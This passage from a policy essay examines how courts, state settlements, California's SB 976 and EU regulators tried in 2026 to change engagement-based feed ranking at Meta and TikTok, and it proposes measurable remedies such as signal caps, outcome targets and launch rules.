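Low take-up also limits how much even an effective control can help. If a button cut people's exposure to a harmful topic by 84% but only 0.029% of users pressed it, total exposure would fall by about 0.02%. A default that cut exposure by just 5% for 80% of users would reduce the total by 4%, more than 160 times as much. The button would do somewhat better if the people who saw harmful posts most often were the most likely to press it.

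Controls do even less to change what people post. If one reader in a hundred gets a different feed, a political party that gains readers by attacking its opponents will hardly notice, just as it would hardly notice a small A/B test.

When European regulators issued preliminary findings against TikTok's feed in November 2026, the company replied that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues that platforms should instead build feeds on people's stated preferences by default. A company that did this could still let users switch back to the engagement ranking, so they would keep most of the freedom that makes controls attractive.

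The platform would still have to choose the default, which requires a central judgment about quality, but it already makes such a judgment by choosing engagement. A default can also be too weak to matter much. TikTok's management was willing to accept a 5% fall in the time that minors and heavy users spent on the app as a result of its screen-time tools. That is 12 minutes a day for a teenager who uses the app for four hours.

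## Can courts and regulators order a different metric?

Since few people change their settings, governments have tried to change the defaults. In 2026 they did this mainly through a court order, a legal settlement, a state law and European regulation. None of these has yet forced a company to stop ranking by engagement. Most of the changes so far limit how long teenagers can use an app or when it may send them notifications, without changing how it ranks the posts they see.

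| Route | Effect on ranking | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order: New Mexico v. Meta | Stops Meta recommending teenagers' accounts to adults they aren't connected to, but doesn't change how it ranks posts | Meta has said it will appeal |
| Settlement: Meta and 51 attorneys general | Lets teenagers choose a chronological feed, but keeps the ranked feed as the default | In force, with product changes due by about the end of February 2027 |
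| State law: California's SB 976 | Bars feeds based on a minor's past behaviour unless a parent consents | A judge refused to block it in August |
| Regulation: the EU's Digital Services Act | Requires companies to reduce serious risks, including those from recommendations | Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta |

### New Mexico's request to change the algorithm

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in two phases. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. Jurors had to count the people under 18 who would not have used Meta's apps if the company had properly informed them of the risks. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total came to $375 million. The California verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design came the next day.

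Jury verdicts can make a harmful product expensive for a company, but they don't require a particular way of ranking posts. Meta could comply with the law at issue in the New Mexico case by describing the risks accurately, without changing its ranking.

In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the First Judicial District Court decided without a jury whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. A judge who finds one can order the defendant to end it, so the state could use this phase to seek changes to the ranking. The Associated Press (2026) reported that prosecutors wanted fundamental changes to Meta's apps and algorithms. Hendrix (2026) reported in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* that they also asked the judge to make Meta remove infinite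 scroll and autoplay, and KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reported that they asked him to appoint an independent monitor.

The order doesn't quote the proposals about ranking, but Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, described possible alternatives in his testimony. He said Meta could optimise for educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, and ask users more often what they value. He also suggested relying less on impulsive behaviour and judging changes by their long-run value instead of by very short experiments. Engagement seems to have mattered even more in teenagers' feeds than in adults', since Meta's researchers described teen ranking in a 2023 presentation as "especially driven by engagement terms".

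On 6 August 2026 Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people, a causal claim that researchers still dispute. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion in May (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*) and $953 million in June (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). Biedscheid limited the spending to five years instead of 15 and reduced the amount because other companies shared responsibility. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million, or about a day and a half of Meta's advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate.

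He also ordered Meta to change the apps for New Mexico users under 18. It must stop most notifications to them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

The limit averages three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. Someone who used Instagram for 46 minutes a day, the average in Meta's internal milestones for 2026, would reach 23 hours a month. The heaviest 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, and would have to cut that by more than a third.

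### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Biedscheid rejected all of the state's proposals for the design of Meta's algorithms, calling them "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". That complaint is fair if the proposals resembled Narayanan's list. A court that orders Meta to give more weight to well-being has no way to tell when Meta has complied, and would have to keep settling disputes about product design. Biedscheid compared this to putting a factory into receivership, where someone the court appoints runs the business, just to reduce its pollution. He refused the monitor for a similar reason. The state wanted the monitor to choose the standards as well as check whether Meta met them.

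He also thought an order about ranking would probably violate federal law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power over speech. Section 230, a 1996 statute, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. Section 230 had not protected Meta from the lawsuit itself, because the state's claim was about the design of the apps. But a new ranking would directly change how the apps display people's posts. Biedscheid had the same worry about infinite scroll and autoplay. He was willing to restrict notifications and like counts because he considered them the features least connected to content.

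He also feared that restricting Meta alone could threaten the viability of its platforms, because rivals such as YouTube and TikTok use the same features but were not defendants. He thought legislatures or government agencies should regulate features that the whole industry uses. His fear about viability seems too pessimistic when the changes to ranking are modest. The gentler rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge barely reduced time on Facebook and increased it on X. An order that covered only teenagers in New Mexico would affect Meta even less.

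The judge did prohibit Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them. In 2020 a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. The judge's rule is a constraint, since it applies however likely the adult is to follow the account, and a single forbidden recommendation is enough to prove a violation. Biedscheid was evidently willing to change what a recommendation system produces when the rule was precise and didn't restrict what people post.

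The order may not take effect for a long time. Meta has said it will appeal, and it has no deadline for introducing the measures, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, said the appeal could take "months, if not years" (KANW, 2026). The five-year period for the measures pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

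*State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing from Torrez's New Mexico Department of Justice, calls for new laws that would mandate age verification and overhaul consumer protection, but makes no recommendation about ranking.

### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The agreement is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce once a judge signs it. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, signed it the same day, although the Daily Journal reported that she was concerned about ways around the new parental controls. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, notes that Texas made its own deal for $1 billion and that Florida is still suing.

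According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day and lock them out overnight, and it has six months to make the product changes. This limit is much tighter than New Mexico's, which would allow a teenager to spend eight hours in the app on a Saturday. Meta will also hide like counts by default for teenagers, more than seven years after Instagram began testing the idea in Project Daisy, and must drop some filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.

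Under the settlement, the default feed will still be ranked. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed without personalisation, and Meta must remind them of this four times a year. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the settlement leaves the ranked feed "largely untouched" and objects that it puts the burden of choosing something safer on young people and their parents. Few teenagers are likely to switch, because people rarely use other optional settings.

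A two-hour daily limit changes Meta's incentives a little. Suppose a new ranking would make teenagers stay 10% longer. A teenager who spends an hour a day on the apps would stay another six minutes, but one who already reaches the limit couldn't stay any longer. Meta therefore gains nothing from trying to keep teenagers on the apps past two hours, but it still gains from raising a teenager's use from one hour to two. It could also make up for some lost time by showing more ads per minute.

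The settlement guarantees the states $12 billion, paid over ten years, which is about 18 days of Meta's advertising revenue at its recent rate. Roughly $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If they do, Meta must also extend the overnight block and tighten the daily limit.

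This arrangement reduces the disadvantage of moving first, because teenagers who reach Meta's limit would otherwise have a reason to open TikTok. Meta (2026) made the same argument when it announced the deal, writing that the protections would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too.

Keller objects that Meta is in effect paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for this. The terms also give the states a financial reason to seek time limits from Meta's rivals, even if another remedy would be better. A rival that offered a much better default feed but no daily limit might not count as having equivalent obligations.

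### The auditor

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on the choice of auditor. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

This gives someone outside Meta unusually good access. But the settlement doesn't require Meta to change the ranked feed, so the auditor can check that the chronological option works without having to assess whether the default feed harms anyone. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta should have "effectiveness obligations" that lead to substantially different results from those of its earlier safety measures.

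The public will learn little from the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents won't see the data. The public will get only summaries, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private, such as details that would help predators avoid detection, but those reasons don't apply to results such as how many teenagers evade the overnight block.

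### TikTok's deal with Alabama

About a month after Meta's settlement, TikTok settled with Alabama alone. Keller reports that TikTok's promises about its product look similar to Meta's, sometimes with identical wording, but considers them "pretty weak" by comparison. Alabama gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

TikTok's extra payment depends on what other states accept, so Alabama has a financial reason to recommend TikTok's terms to its neighbours, even if they could negotiate better ones themselves. Meta's extra payments depend on what its rivals accept. If Keller is right that TikTok's promises are weaker, its deal may not be close enough to Meta's to help trigger the stricter limits on Facebook and Instagram.

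### California's law on feeds for minors

California has gone further than the settlements by restricting the ranked feed itself. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without verifiable parental consent. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as personalised streams built from a user's past behaviour. The law turns personalisation off by default for minors and limits their default feed to an hour a day. By 2027, companies must also assess whether each user is a minor.

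SB 976 restricts the information a ranking may use, but it doesn't set the metric the ranking optimises. A feed that showed every teenager the posts with the most comments nationwide would not depend on any one teenager's history, so the law, as Stanciuc describes it, would seem to allow it. This feed couldn't learn that a particular girl lingers on diet videos, which would remove one of the main worries about teenagers, but it would still favour posts that start arguments.

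Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block the contested parts of the law while they challenged it. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, the day before the New Mexico order, because he thought their free-speech claims were unlikely to succeed. The companies relied on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about moderating content.

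Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, since a company that bans posts promoting self-harm is making a value judgment. He thought personalisation was different because a platform can show someone cat videos based on a prediction that the person will watch them, without its executives having any opinion about cats. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to be interested in. He was ruling on whether to block the law for now, so the companies can still argue in court that he was wrong.

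Davila's argument applies better to the predictions in a value model than to the weights. People have to choose the weights, and companies could argue that this choice is editorial. That argument would be weak for a weight they chose because it increased visits in an A/B test, and much stronger for one they chose to promote reliable news.

If other courts follow Davila, a company that ranks by its own idea of quality will have more constitutional protection than one that ranks by predicted engagement. A law restricting the use of engagement signals would then be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one dictating which posts companies should consider good, because the second would replace the companies' value judgment with the state's.

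### Free speech and the settlements

Companies' two main legal defences can also conflict. The First Amendment may protect a feed if it is the company's own expression, but Section 230 covers only what other people post. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in the case of a child who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect the company from some of the claims.

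Biedscheid cited that decision when he allowed New Mexico's claim, then gave Section 230 as one reason not to change Meta's ranking. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the First Amendment would be the more serious obstacle. Section 230 has also become a weaker defense against design claims elsewhere. PPC Land reports that in April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the law did not bar that state's design claims against Meta.

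Courts can block even measures that seem to have little to do with speech. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, points out that in 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a provision of a California law similar to hiding like counts, a measure Biedscheid thought was safe. The court held that the provision was not the least restrictive way to protect minors' mental health.

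Kosseff, a legal fellow at The Future of Free Speech, thinks the states used the settlement to get restrictions they could not have imposed directly. He calls this jawboning, meaning government pressure on a company to limit speech that the government may not limit itself. He doubts that Meta agreed freely, because it had warned that the litigation could cost it up to $1.4 trillion. The settlement also requires Meta to reduce teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content", including gambling and risky stunts, and to work out which users are adults. Identifying adults makes it harder to use the apps anonymously. Keller also worries that the people affected, including children, had no real opportunity to challenge the terms.

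The states can reply that Meta had excellent lawyers and could have let the jury decide. Both sides also agreed in the consent judgment that neither had acted under duress. People usually settle lawsuits because they fear a worse result, so if that fear alone made an agreement coercive, a state could hardly ever settle with a media company. Haley Hinkle of the child advocacy group Fairplay goes further, arguing that Meta has admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. That doesn't follow, because a defendant can agree to things a court could not have ordered.

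The objection about users is harder to answer, since Meta can't waive their rights. But the objection applies more strongly to the limits Meta accepted than to a change in ranking. A teenager who has used up her two hours can't read anything in the app. If Meta instead gave less weight to predicted comments, she could still find every post, though some would appear further down. The writers of those posts would lose some readers, as writers do whenever a company changes a weight.

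### Europe's duty to reduce risk

European regulators aren't bound by the First Amendment, and they have asked more of platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services create serious risks to society, such as harm to minors or to mental health. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks. Companies choose the measures, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides whether they are good enough.

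The Commission first issues preliminary findings, which the company can answer before any final decision. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. At Meta's recent revenue, the maximum would be about $14 billion, which is more than the guaranteed part of its American settlement and could be due much sooner.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It faulted TikTok's risk assessment for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also thought TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic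 design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting its recommendations.

The Commission has objected that TikTok ignored night-time use, and has thereby identified quantities the company should monitor. It has not told TikTok what its recommendations should optimise. A company could use these quantities as guardrail metrics and reject any new ranking that raised minors' use after midnight.

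On 10 July the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook, naming the same four kinds of feature. PPC Land points out that a few weeks later Biedscheid declined to restrict most of them. He did restrict notifications, so the two authorities disagree mainly about scrolling, autoplay and recommendations.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The Commission's latest findings concern ranking more directly. On 6 November it preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed, "For You", breaches the DSA because of what it calls the rabbit hole effect. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that endless exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm mental health, particularly among minors and vulnerable adults.

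These findings challenge an assumption behind most engagement ranking, that watching or liking a video is a sign of wanting more videos like it. Even a small difference in how people watch can have a large effect once the system learns from it. Suppose 10% of a teenager's feed is about sadness. She finishes 60% of those videos and 40% of the others, and after each update the system sets the share of sad videos to match their share of the videos she finished:

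| Updates | Share of the feed about sadness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 10 | 87% |

In this example, her habits never change, and she still finishes 40% of the other videos. Real systems are more complicated and usually add some variety, so TikTok's feed may not behave this way. But the example shows why a company can't treat the growth in sad videos as evidence that she wants them more than before.

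The same process would give a keen cook more recipes, and few people would object. The number of videos finished doesn't distinguish the cook from the unhappy teenager. A company could ask both whether they want more such videos, or limit the share of a minor's feed that any one sensitive theme can fill. At a limit of 20%, the teenager's feed would stop changing after the second update. But TikTok would need a classifier to recognise videos about sadness, and it might also hold back videos that help people cope with sadness.

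TikTok's reply that users already control their feeds has some basis, because the "not interested" button reduced unwanted topics in tests with automated accounts. But someone absorbed in sad videos may not press it, and the Commission had already found in February that TikTok's screen-time tools did not seem to work well. The reply would be more persuasive if TikTok could show that the teenagers most at risk use the controls.

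### What a measurable order would say

A better-drafted request might have addressed Biedscheid's complaint about vague proposals. *Designing Technology Remedies*, a framework by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Tech Justice Law and the University of Southern California's Neely Center, divides remedies into three elements. Harm prevention changes how a company designs its product, harm mitigation helps users avoid bad experiences or respond to them, and governance provides measurement and oversight.

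Meta's settlement includes all three, with hidden like counts as prevention, new parental tools as mitigation and the auditor as governance. For the ranking of posts, however, it offers only mitigation, in the form of an optional feed. An order for prevention would have to change the default feed, and there are at least three ways to write one:

| What the order controls | Example for users under 18 |
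|---|---|
| A signal | A predicted comment may count for no more than two predicted likes |
| A result | The share of posts that teenagers say they did not want to see must fall from 20% to 18% within a year |
| Launch decisions | No new ranking may launch if it raises use between midnight and 5 a.m. by more than 0.1% |

An order about a signal is easy to check but easy to get around. If a court capped the comment weight at 5, a company with weights of 1 for likes and 15 for comments could divide every weight by three and leave the ranking of posts unchanged. The example in the table avoids this by limiting the ratio between the weights. But the company could still add a new signal that favours the same posts, such as the time people spend reading comments. A system that generates its recommendations with one large model may have no separate comment weight to limit.

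An order about a result leaves the company free to choose its methods, so a judge would not have to manage the product. It also depends less on how the ranking works, and it need not favour any subject or opinion. But it requires a good survey. With 10,000 answers before the change and 10,000 after, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.1 percentage points, so the auditor could detect a fall from 20% to 18%. With 1,000 answers each time, the margin would be about 3.4 points, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

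Teenagers' opinions of their feeds may also change for reasons unrelated to the ranking, such as an election or the end of the school year. The company could introduce the new ranking for a random half of teenagers first and for the rest a few months later. This would give the auditor a fair comparison without leaving anyone on the old feed permanently. The auditor should write the survey question, since the wording can change the result.

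Biedscheid did set one target for a result, requiring Meta to improve the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% by the end of the five-year period. If it now detects 60 of every 100 items, it would need to detect 63. This is more measurable than a promise of greater effort, but Meta reports its own starting rate, and no one can easily know how much material it misses. If Meta's first estimate were too low, it could meet the target without detecting anything more.

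An order about launch decisions would change the test that a new ranking has to pass. It would suit a company that has already reached a tolerable level of night-time use and needs to stay there, but it would not reduce harm from the existing ranking. Because small increases can add up, the order would also need to limit the combined effect of successive changes, which the company could measure with a holdout.

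None of these drafts would remove the legal obstacles. Biedscheid might still refuse all three because each would affect how Meta displays posts. Under Davila's reasoning, a rule about engagement signals would have a better chance, particularly if a legislature applied it to every platform, which would also address the concern about harming one competitor.

Whichever draft a court or legislature chose, someone outside the company would need to see the weights, the survey answers and the results of launch tests. The auditor in Meta's settlement could probably get all of these. Outside researchers could check some of the effects, and Biedscheid's order would help them by requiring Meta to keep its research library open. It also puts university boards, instead of Meta, in charge of deciding which researchers qualify.

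The order should also state what happens if the company misses its target. In New Mexico the state can return to court for further measures or penalties, which could take years. An order could instead require the company to switch off personalised recommendations for teenagers until it met the target. A company that expected this to reduce visits would have a commercial reason to improve its default feed.
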